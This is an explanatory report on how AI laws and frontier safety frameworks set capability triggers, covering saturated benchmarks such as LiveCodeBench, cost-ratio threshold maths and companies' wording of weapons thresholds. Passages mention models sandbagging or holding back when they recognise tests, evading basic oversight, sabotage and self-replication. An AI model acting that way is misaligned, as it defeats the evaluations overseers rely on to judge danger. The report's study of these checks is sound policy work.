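# How to choose observable capability triggers for AI laws and company policies as benchmarks saturate

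## What a capability trigger is and why benchmark scores go out of date

A capability trigger is a rule that requires the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to take a specified step, such as carrying out a safety review, adding safeguards or holding back the release, once testers see that the model can do a certain thing. AI companies began writing such rules into their own policies in 2023, and legislatures have since taken up the idea. Many of the rules depend on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks that yield a score, and these scores go out of date quickly.

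A rule from Magic, a start-up that develops AI models for programming, shows how quickly benchmark scores go out of date. The rule is central to Magic's "AGI Readiness Policy" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). The policy existed by August 2024, when it was mentioned in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rule. If a Magic model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public collection of programming-competition problems, the company would add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before substantial further development or any public release.

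Two years later, a score of 50% no longer singles out the strongest coding models. The testing company Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores have bunched near the top. On the final leaderboard of Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench*, dated 1 September 2026, the best model scores 90.52%, and 117 of the 143 entries score above 50%. OpenAI's o1, a leading model of late 2024, scores 50.26%. Most of the entries below 50% are models from 2024 and early 2025, and the rest are a few small or fast newer ones. The comparison across years is rough, because LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems and the sentence that sets Magic's threshold doesn't name a version of the test, but 50% is now an ordinary score.

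### Who uses capability triggers, and why they act before harm

By August 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies of this kind, now usually called frontier safety frameworks. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". Legal duties have since added to these voluntary commitments, and Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance document for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and for the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act.

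Most law on dangerous products punishes or compensates harm after it has happened, whereas a capability trigger applies beforehand. One reason to act early is the size of the possible harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concerns incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", for which compensation would be worth little. Preparation time is another reason. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an association of AI developers, points out that protection against biological or cyber attack may take a long time to prepare, so a developer has to know in advance when to begin. Some releases are also hard to reverse. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) notes that anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model,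 may be able to undo its training to refuse harmful requests. Once a developer has published the weights, safeguards invented later do not reach existing copies.

Capability triggers allow early action, but an ability is only an indirect sign of danger. The Forum acknowledges in its brief that a capability threshold can overlook how people will use a system. A limit on estimated risk would be more direct. Aviation regulators have such limits, but they can draw on long accident records and well-understood ways of failing, which AI lacks. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to apply but reveals less about what the model can do. Capability triggers are a compromise, and the Carnegie Endowment stresses that they spare developers the costly safeguards if their models lack the dangerous ability.

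### The four parts of a trigger

Every trigger has four parts, whether or not its text keeps them apart.

| Part | What it settles | Magic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event | What must be observed | Magic's models are capable enough to risk "setting a new state-of-the-art in dangerous AI capabilities" |
| Measure | How anyone can tell | Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, with private coding tests as an alternative |
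| Threshold | The level at which the trigger fires | Above 50% on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run |
| Response | What must then be done | Dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards, before substantial further development or public release |

Any one of them can fail while the other three are sound. The event, for example, can leave out the danger it was meant to capture. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk from automated research to be very low because its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objected that full automation is the wrong thing to look for. If AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously and increase the risk. A more accurate test would not have helped, because it would still have measured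 the wrong event.

A measure fails when it does not track the event it is meant to detect. Skill at competition programming is some guide to a model's skill at writing attack software but a poor guide to its knowledge of pathogens. Drafters can hide this gap by defining the ability as the score. An early version of Anthropic's policy, which METR reprints, referred to early signs of autonomous self-replication (a model's ability to copy itself to other machines and keep itself running) "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. Under a literal reading, a model that fails the tasks because the testers set it up badly lacks the ability by definition. If the text states the event separately from the score, someone can object that the test was wrong.

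Magic's threshold failed for a different reason. It was a fixed number meant to mark a new state of the art, and it stopped doing so as other companies' models improved. A threshold can also be too high from the start. *Independent evaluation bodies must make the threshold determinations*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is true of the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. One of that level's two indicators requires AI progress to run at five times its earlier pace for several months. The essay estimates that the trigger would fire only after the equivalent of about three years of ordinary progress.

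The response to a trigger may not exist when the trigger is met. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, also on LessWrong, lists rules that a cautious person might have written in 2020, such as a pause once AI shows what looks like deceptive behaviour. It argues that models have since met, or nearly met, every condition on the list, and that nobody knows which safeguards would now be appropriate. A list written in hindsight is weak evidence of what anyone would have signed in 2020, but people can still agree that they have observed a trigger event and have no response ready.

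### How a score and an ability come apart

Of the four parts, the measure needs the most upkeep, and four terms describe most of its troubles.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the top that it no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found high or very high saturation in 29. Even among those released within the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, so if a law takes two years to pass, a benchmark written into it could easily be saturated by the time the law takes effect. Saturation is not always a defect, however, because near-perfect scores on a valid benchmark can mean that models have mastered the task. Anyone writing a trigger needs to know whether the scores reflect mastery or a flaw in the benchmark.

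Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software repair tasks from public projects whose code is commonly used for training. OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. The investigation also found faulty tasks, which lower scores. Of 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model often failed, 59.4% (about 82) had faults, mostly checks that rejected correct solutions or required things the task never mentioned. A model that had never seen the answers could therefore hardly score above 84% on the full 500, and would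 almost certainly have missed a trigger set at 90%.

Gaming means raising or lowering a measured score without a matching change in the model's ability. The simplest way to raise a score is to train the model directly on the test questions, which helps a company that wants to advertise. A company subject to a trigger has a reason to lower the score instead, because a low score means it doesn't have to take the actions the trigger requires. The model itself might also hold back during a test, which researchers call sandbagging.

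Elicitation is the work testers do to get the best performance they can from a model. Poor elicitation can lower a model's score enough to decide whether a trigger fires. On the Vals AI leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scores 78.97% with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 46.09% with it off. Under a rule like Magic's, the first score would trigger a review and the second would not. A threshold is therefore incomplete unless it states the test conditions.

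### What saturation does to a trigger

A saturated test can make a trigger useless, because the trigger may fire all the time or have nothing left to signal.

A trigger fires constantly when a rule orders a review of each new model above a certain score and every new model gets there. If the test is sound and all these models really have the dangerous ability, the trigger is firing correctly, and it makes sense to make the safeguards standard. But the people in charge often cannot tell whether the test is sound, and then they begin to explain the results away. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a test of automated influence campaigns in which a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result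 as inconclusive because the test appears saturated and the targets were simulated people. Both are good reasons, but they could also be given for every later model, so a high score on this test can no longer oblige anyone to act.

A trigger has no further effect once models have passed its threshold. Magic's rule requires a new policy only once, so a later rise from 55% to 90% triggers nothing more, however much the underlying ability has grown. Companies have a similar problem when they use a test to show that a model is safe. A score below the threshold is evidence that the model lacks the ability, but once models routinely score above it, companies lose that evidence and need another kind.

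Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so, according to METR, the company based its finding mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey asked, among other things, whether the model could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 employees had chosen it, their answers would have fit a risk of 1% as well as one of 45%. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests and the model's months of public use without credible reports of such automation. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its original tests contributed little to it.

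### False alarms, misses and staleness

Trigger designs can be compared on three standards. A false alarm occurs when a trigger fires but the dangerous ability or condition is absent. For example, a new model that scored 60% on LiveCodeBench today would set off a rule like Magic's, even though more than a hundred entries would rank above it and nobody would seriously expect it to set a new state of the art in anything dangerous. A false alarm wastes a review, may delay a release, and makes people less attentive the next time the trigger fires.

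A trigger misses when it fails to fire even though the dangerous ability or condition is present. Magic's threshold would miss a model with expert knowledge of pathogens but mediocre programming ability, and it might miss a model that programs well but was tested with its reasoning switched off. Misses are harder to count than false alarms because a trigger that doesn't fire usually leads to no review that could uncover the mistake.

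A trigger becomes stale when it loses its meaning because the world has changed while its measure or threshold has stayed the same. This doesn't happen on a specific date, and it can happen even if nobody made a mistake when writing the rule. The Vals AI page is a small example. Below the notice that LiveCodeBench is saturated, an older paragraph still recommends the benchmark as one that "remains challenging".

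Raising a threshold generally leads to fewer false alarms but more misses, and lowering it does the reverse. No threshold can keep a rule from going out of date, so someone needs to have the duty of reviewing it. Applying any of the three standards also requires some knowledge of the ability from a source other than the score. METR had such knowledge about Opus 4.6. The manipulation test of Mythos 5.1 used simulated people and could not provide that knowledge, so nobody can say whether the score was a false alarm or a correct warning until better evidence exists.

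## Deciding what the trigger sets off and what errors it can afford

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm each one does, which depends on the response the trigger sets off. A needless review takes up some staff time, while a needless pause holds back a product and whatever good it would have done. A drafter who picks the score before the response sets an error rate without knowing how much harm the errors will do. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had this gap because, according to the Carnegie Endowment, it listed capability levels and possible safeguards but left the company to match them case by case.

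Settling both in advance also makes it harder to bend the rule once a result is in. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice lets providers choose how much risk they accept but requires them to define the risk tiers beforehand, so that they can't shift them just before a release. Judgements made without a set threshold can vary widely. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians which ones had cracks. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) report in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that nobody controlled how sure a technician had to be before answering yes, and false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%.

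### The cost-ratio rule

Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous capability, given everything the testers know. Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, which is the harm a response would have prevented minus the losses the response itself would have caused.

A company that responds loses F if the capability is absent, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. A company that does nothing loses M if the capability is present, so its expected loss is p × M. Responding is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × F is less than p × M. Adding p × F to both sides turns this into F < p × (F + M), and so the company should respond when

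p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Medicine has used the same calculation for decades. *The threshold model revisited* credits it to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat for malaria when it is not very likely, because delay can kill, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

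Suppose a miss causes a loss of 50, in any unit, an unnecessary review a loss of 1, and an unnecessary pause a loss of 20. A review is then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1/51, or about 2%, and a pause if it is above 20/70, or about 29%. A company that thinks a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous should therefore review it but not pause it. One measure may need two thresholds, a low score that sets off the review and a higher one that sets off the pause. Swets and colleagues likewise allow for two or three thresholds on one scale when the available actions range from mild to drastic, and pandemic planners have built graded alert levels on a similar idea.

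Both figures rest on simplifications that a drafter should check. A review prevents harm only if it finds the danger and leads to safeguards. If it does so half the time, the loss from skipping a needed review falls from 50 to 25, and the break-even probability rises to about 4%. The 29% for a pause compares pausing with doing nothing, although the company could also review first. Suppose the review catches nine in ten dangerous models and never flags a safe one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, reviewing first has an average loss of 1 + 5p, because a tenth of dangerous models still slip through at a loss of 50 each. Pausing at once has an average loss of 20 × (1 − p), so it is the better choice only when p is above 76%. That figure assumes that no harm happens during the review, so it is too high for a model that the public is already using. Pauker and colleagues added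 this middle option in 1980, as *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* recounts. In their version, a doctor should investigate above one probability and can start treatment without further tests above a higher one.

Some responses are quick and inexpensive enough to need no trigger. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, argues that these can begin once a risk seems "even somewhat plausible". He reserves formal if-then commitments for measures that are very expensive, need long preparation, or significantly delay useful applications.

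### From a score to a probability

To turn a test score into the probability that a model is dangerous, testers need the base rate, which is the share of all models that are dangerous. Suppose 2 of 20 new models a year are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. The test would produce an expected 1.8 true alarms (90% of 2) and 3.6 false alarms (20% of 18) a year. Only one alarm in three would be real, even though the test catches nearly every dangerous model.

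With the costs above, the test is still useful. An alarm raises the probability of danger from 10% to 33%, which is more than enough to justify a review and just enough to justify a pause if the only alternative is to do nothing. A clear result lowers the probability to 1.4%, because about 0.2 of the 14.6 models expected to pass are dangerous. A review is worthwhile only at 2% or above, so the company can skip it for those models, whereas without the test it would have had to review all 20.

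If one model in a hundred were dangerous, instead of one in ten, only about one alarm in 23 would be real. The company should still review after an alarm, but a pause would make no sense. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) make the general point that scientists who let social values affect how much evidence they demand can't set that threshold without base-rate information, however clear their values are.

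Swets and colleagues give a formula that puts base rates and costs together. It comes from signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for electronic signals. In the terms used here, the trigger should fire at the score where

(how common the score is among dangerous models) / (how common it is among safe ones) = (share of safe models / share of dangerous models) × (F / M).

In the example there are nine safe models for each dangerous one. For a pause, the right-hand side is 9 × 20/50, or 3.6, so the threshold should be the score that is 3.6 times as common among dangerous models as among safe ones. For a review, it is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, so the threshold should be a score that safe models get more than five times as often as dangerous ones. Such a low threshold is reasonable because a review is a small burden.

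Few drafters will know these frequencies well, but the formula shows which way a threshold should move when they change. The makers of early HIV tests set their thresholds for screening donated blood and did not change them when clinics began testing people. Swets and colleagues cite groups with infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. With costs held equal, the ratio on the left of the formula should have ranged from about 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate to nearly 1 for the group with the highest. Similarly, if dangerous capabilities become more common among new AI models, a threshold that made sense when they were rare will be too high, even if the test and the costs haven't changed.

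### What a second test adds

A second test can cut false alarms or misses, depending on how the rule combines the results. The table gives yearly figures for the same 20 models, with a miss still costing 50. It assumes that the second test is as accurate as the first and that their errors are independent, and it leaves out the cost of running the tests.

| The trigger fires when | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Cost of errors if the response is a review | Cost of errors if the response is a pause |
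|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only test flags the model | 1.80 | 3.60 | 0.20 | 13.6 | 82.0 |
| Both tests flag it | 1.62 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 19.7 | 33.4 |
| Either test flags it | 1.98 | 6.48 | 0.02 | 7.5 | 130.6 |

If both tests must agree, 69% of alarms are real instead of 33%, but misses nearly double. That trade-off suits a pause but not a review. If either test alone can raise an alarm, almost no cases are missed, but more than three-quarters of alarms are false. A company can accept that when an alarm leads to a review. If it paused every time, it would lose more to errors than the 100 a year it would lose by never pausing. Sensitive triggers, which fire on weak evidence, should therefore set off responses that do little harm when the alarm is false, and more disruptive responses should require the tests to agree.

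A rare danger can remain unlikely even after two positive results. Swets and colleagues cite the screening of company employees, about 0.3% of whom had HIV. An employee who tested positive on both the screening test and a more conclusive second test had a 13% probability of being infected.

The gain also depends on the tests failing for different reasons. Suppose half of each test's false alarms come from leaked questions that both tests use. Requiring both tests to agree then leaves about 2 false alarms a year instead of 0.72, and 45% of alarms are real instead of 69%. If the tests share all their errors, the second one adds nothing, and a drafter who treats them as independent will count the same information twice.

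Shared misses are more worrying, because a model that recognises when it is being tested could hold back on every test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses information theory to describe the problem. If everything the testers see passes through one strategy that the model adopts under test, the results together can carry no more information than that strategy lets through, however many tests there are. If both tests in the example missed the same models, the rule that fires on either test would miss 0.2 dangerous models a year, ten times the figure in the table. A useful second test should therefore differ in kind from the first. For instance, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre has proposed pairing capability triggers with safety benchmarks.

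### How far below the feared level to set the threshold

Capabilities grow between tests and safeguards take time to build, but the calculation so far has assumed that testers assess a model only once. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Anthropic had to greatly expand its security and other safety teams to have a reasonable chance of meeting its own next safety standard in time. The Endowment proposes a buffer, so that the trigger fires when tests suggest that the capability is near, before it is clearly present.

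The size of the buffer depends on the time between tests, the time needed to put the response in place, and the speed at which the measure rises. One such measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the doubling time on METR's current fit as about 129 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 104 to 158. Suppose a company fears what a model could do at a time horizon of 40 hours, tests every 90 days and needs 60 days to install safeguards. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the threshold on one test, and the company doesn't discover that it has crossed the threshold until the next test 90 days later. Adding the 60 days for safeguards, the threshold has to leave room for 150 days of progress. The time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(150/129), or about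 2.2, in that period, so the threshold should be about 18 hours. With a doubling time of 104 days, the fast end of the confidence interval, it would be about 15 hours.

The speed estimate can go out of date. METR's earlier figure was a doubling every seven months, according to *METR time horizons now 10x/year*. A drafter who relied on it would have set the threshold at about 25 hours. At the current pace, a model just below that level would reach 40 hours in about 91 days, just after the next test and two months before the safeguards were ready. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that its measurements may lag behind releases or skip some models, so the calculation should use the longest interval likely to occur between tests rather than the planned one. Because capability can jump with each new model, the buffer should at least cover the largest recent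 jump.

A trigger set at 18 hours leaves a buffer, but it will also fire on many models that are still well short of 40 hours. That is acceptable if the trigger starts a review or the building of safeguards, but it would be wasteful if it stopped all development. Testing every 45 days instead of every 90 would allow a threshold of about 23 hours, and having the safeguards ready beforehand would allow an even higher one.

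Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use "margin of safety" differently, to mean an allowance for errors in risk estimates. They want it to be larger where the harm is more severe and harder to undo. Dutch nuclear rules are likewise much stricter about larger disasters, requiring an accident that kills ten times as many people to be a hundred times less likely. A drafter can include this aversion to large disasters in M or in a separate margin, but including it in both would count it twice.

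### When nobody knows the costs or the probability

Koessler and colleagues largely accept the objection that F, M and p are all guesses when the harm is a catastrophe that has never happened. They point out that there is no accident record and that companies and governments each hold information the other lacks.

Part of the reply is that the rule needs only the ratio of the losses, and often only roughly. At a 10% chance of danger, a review with a loss of 1 is justified for any M above 9, so people who put M at 50 and people who put it at 500 can agree to hold one. They would find it harder to agree on a pause with a loss of 20, because the break-even probability is 29% for the first group and about 4% for the second. Not knowing the losses is therefore a much weaker argument against responses with small losses than against those with large ones. A company that refuses to estimate the ratio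 still implies something about it when it sets a threshold. If it will pause only when danger is more likely than not, it is treating a miss as no worse than a needless pause.

The probability is harder to estimate. Tests can help, but a clean result may be weak evidence about rare behaviour. Kaur considers a set of 520 prompts that produces no harmful output, and asks how much this should lower the odds that a model has a worrying rate of harm rather than a rate half as high. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the odds fall to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. A 10% probability would then drop to 0.8%, low enough to skip a review. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, the odds fall only to about three-quarters of their earlier value, and the 10% becomes 8%.

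For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues would not base a decision on a risk estimate alone. They recommend that companies first state how much risk is acceptable, then map the ways a capability could lead to harm, and use the result as one input in setting capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and safe design principles. The cost-ratio rule can have about the same weight as a risk estimate. It is good for spotting a threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten, but not for deciding whether a pause should begin at 20% or 30%.

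A very large value of M can make the trigger useless. If a miss is assigned a loss of 5,000 and a pause a loss of 20, pausing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds 0.4%. The test in the example leaves a 1.4% chance of danger even after a clear result, so the company would have to pause every model whatever its score. It would need a much better test, a safeguard with a smaller loss than a pause, or a standing restriction that doesn't depend on test results.

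### When the company would rather not fire

A company has more reason to keep a score low when the response is more costly. The company bears most of the cost of a pause, while most of the harm from a miss falls on other people. If it counts the full 20 for a pause but only 10 of the 50 for a miss, the cost-ratio rule gives it a break-even probability of 67% instead of 29%. It can choose the lower of two defensible estimates and so reach the decision it prefers without breaking any rule.

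Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that fixing the acceptable risk in advance can make this worse. It stops a company from deciding afterwards that a high risk was tolerable, but it gives the company more reason to estimate a low one. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require outside assessors. They also propose splitting the question so that no single assessor controls the final figure. For example, one person could judge how far a model helps someone acquire a biological weapon, and another how far it helps someone release it. Ideally, they argue, regulators should set the acceptable level of risk because they have better incentives than companies.

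A company that pauses may also lose ground to a competitor that doesn't. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause that releases a company if a rival outside the commitment comes close to building a more capable model. The clause would make a commitment easier to sign, but would suspend it when competition is closest. The Endowment doesn't expect voluntary commitments alone to keep risks low.

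A company is less tempted to dodge the trigger if the first response is only a review, which costs it 1. The temptation returns when reviewers have to decide whether the model is dangerous, because a finding of danger leads to the pause. Outside assessors are therefore most useful for that decision, and a drafter who can get outsiders into only one part of the process should put them there.

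## Wording the event: how AI companies define their triggers

Anyone deciding whether a model is dangerous, inside or outside the company, has to start from the trigger's wording. AI companies use three kinds of triggers. Some name a benchmark and a score. Some describe an ability and let assessors judge from all the evidence whether the model has it. Others describe a harm, or a scenario leading to one, that the model must not make possible.

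Three questions expose most weaknesses in a trigger's wording. Could two competent assessors disagree about whether a model meets the trigger? Could a model that isn't dangerous meet it, causing a false alarm? Could the trigger miss a dangerous model?

### Eight wordings of one danger

The table compares how eight companies word the same danger, help with biological or chemical weapons. The entries for the first three companies come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The other five follow the texts that METR quoted in December 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its framework.

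| Company and level | Kind of wording | A model meets the threshold if it | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | Ability | gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, "uplift level 1" | Outcome | helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
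| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Ability | significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to get and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage | None stated |
| Microsoft, "High" | Ability | gives a PhD-level expert meaningful help with a novel threat, or a medium-skilled person with a known one | None stated |
| Amazon, "Critical" | Ability | enables a non-expert to produce and use a weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
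| Magic | Ability | enables a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert to make a novel threat | None stated |
| Meta, "Critical" | Outcome | uniquely enables a listed scenario, such as a small group of modest skill succeeding at complex laboratory work | What attackers can do without it |
| xAI | Score | answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | None |

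The choice of baseline affects whether a threshold changes as AI improves. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools of 2021, so its threshold stays fixed. Amazon compares it with whatever research and tools are public at the time, so its threshold can become harder to meet without anyone editing the policy. If a rival released a model that could teach a novice to build a weapon, an Amazon model with the same ability would add little to what people could already get, and might not meet the threshold.

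Companies have some reason to consider rivals' models, since withholding an ability that anyone can get elsewhere may prevent little harm. Google DeepMind does this at a better point in the process, only later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It defines the event itself by comparison with a world without generative AI, so assessors can record that a model has reached the threshold even if the company concludes that the model needs few extra safeguards.

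### Scores on named benchmarks

Two assessors who ran the same version of LiveCodeBench under the same conditions would rarely disagree about whether a model had reached Magic's threshold of "50% accuracy on LiveCodeBench". But the threshold does badly on false alarms and misses, for the reasons already described.

Magic used the score to set a deadline for having proper tests, not to show danger by itself. The policy, as METR quotes it, also included a stricter clause: if those tests weren't ready when a model passed the threshold, Magic would halt further model development until they were. Magic separately promised that, before publicly releasing any model that went beyond the current frontier of coding performance, it would test the model for dangerous capabilities. Because that frontier moves with the industry, this trigger stays useful longer than the 50% threshold.

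Other companies' models probably reached the figure within months, since OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, scores just above it. But the rule counted only Magic's own models, so Magic had no duty to act when its competitors passed the figure. It is unclear whether a Magic model ever did. In December 2025, sixteen months after METR first described the policy, the text METR quoted still described the detailed tests as something Magic would develop.

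xAI's benchmark figures had a shorter life. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the organisation SaferAI. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August the company published the final framework without them. A draft binds nobody, and the order of events doesn't prove that Grok 4 was the reason for the change. Still, the company removed a numerical threshold within weeks of releasing a model that would have crossed it. SaferAI adds that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual public report on a model's tests, despite having promised to share evaluation results.

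For cyber attacks, the final framework relies on outside assessments, which xAI says place its models below a human professional. xAI still requires a model to meet two numerical limits before deployment. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

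Neither limit measures capability. The weapons limit depends on how often the model refuses, so a model could become far more knowledgeable without changing its score. A model that refused 96% of the questions would pass however capable it was, even though someone who got around the refusals would have access to all its knowledge. A model that answered freely but got everything wrong would fail without being dangerous. The MASK limit is also very loose, since a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would meet it.

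Microsoft's scale has a milder version of the same problem. Its "Low" level for weapons includes a model that "does not respond" to questions about developing them, but such a model might be capable of answering. Microsoft's testing rules reduce this risk because they call for fine-tuning and other efforts to bring out a model's full ability. A drafter can avoid the problem by defining the event by what the model could do without its safeguards, and measuring the safeguards separately.

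### Abilities judged on all the evidence

OpenAI defines "Critical", its highest level for cyber attacks, by describing what a model can do. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown security flaws and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches the level if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal.

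Two assessors could easily disagree about how many systems are "many" and which of them count as hardened. A model could meet the description without making the world more dangerous, for example if only defenders had access and they repaired the flaws first. A dangerous model could also fail to meet it. A model that could break into a single operating system used by hospitals and power companies might not satisfy "many", and one that needed an hour of expert help for each attack would not be working without human intervention, even though criminals could provide that help.

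This wording's strength is that it lasts. OpenAI applied it almost unchanged to its model Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026), more than sixteen months after first publishing the wording. By then Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, and OpenAI was worried about contamination. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and also used expert assessments. It did not have to change the threshold, as it would have if the threshold had been tied to an ExploitBench score.

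The weakness of these definitions is that the company interprets them itself. OpenAI decides whether a trigger has been met using "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, makes a recommendation that the company's leadership can accept or reject.

Anthropic, whose early policy defined signs of self-replication by a test score, has moved furthest from fixed scores. In version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe, using whatever evidence exists at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that parties may disagree greatly about what makes a good risk assessment. It concludes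 that third parties should ideally judge the arguments, but this is a recommendation for the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow all such recommendations on its own.

This is a reasonable response to saturated benchmarks, but it makes it hard for outsiders to know in advance which results would meet the trigger. A company could interpret the evidence strictly or leniently under the same wording.

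A drafter can leave assessors much less room to disagree by defining vague terms, without naming a benchmark. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons concerns a well-resourced team that could use a model in place of one of a small number of leading specialists. Footnotes explain that the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, that the "small number" means something like hundreds, and that the baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The weapons must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

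Other companies have also put numbers on the event itself. One of Magic's descriptions of dangerous cyber ability is cutting a malicious expert's cost of finding new flaws at least tenfold. One of Meta's scenarios involves flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find. These figures can't saturate the way a test score can, because they describe the world outside the test. But they are harder to measure. To apply Magic's figure, someone has to estimate the cost of the search with and without the model.

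Whether a model meets a threshold can also depend on how people use it. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage because people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it just by giving an existing model more access. Tests at release would miss this, so companies need to reassess the model against this kind of threshold whenever its role changes.

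### Harms and scenarios the model must not enable

Meta defines its highest threshold by what attackers could achieve. It will stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" at least one of its listed threat scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the risk. The scenarios are fairly concrete; in one, AI breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish for much less than the service costs on the black market.

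To apply such a wording, assessors have to agree on what the model can do and what attackers could do without it, and they may know little about the latter. Meta accepts that a model could also meet the wording without posing the danger, since carrying out a scenario doesn't always lead to catastrophe. When a model meets the wording, Meta pauses and looks for remaining barriers. If it finds some, it adds new scenarios to the framework and repeats the assessment. This could make the list of scenarios more accurate, but it also lets the company redefine the event after a model has met it.

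The word "uniquely" could cause the trigger to miss a dangerous model. If two companies' models could each enable the same attack, neither would do so uniquely, and a literal reader might conclude that neither had met the trigger. The trigger would also miss any threat that nobody thought to list. Meta's scenarios cover cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, while automated AI research appears only as something that might strengthen other capabilities.

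Google DeepMind words its thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks closer to the final harm, referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the damage from each possible outcome weighted by its probability, so an assessor needs to estimate how many people would try an attack, how often they would succeed with the model's help and how much damage would follow. A capability test can inform only part of that estimate, which makes this kind of wording the hardest to check, although it comes closest to what the public cares about.

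In version 3.1, published in April 2026, Google DeepMind also introduced "tracked capability levels" for lesser dangers. One covers help with weapons that could do "significant but not severe harm". The other covers a model's ability to understand its situation and get around basic oversight. The previous version described this ability almost identically, but only as an illustration. Reaching it now leads to periodic risk assessments. The company requires a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe to use, only at the higher critical levels.

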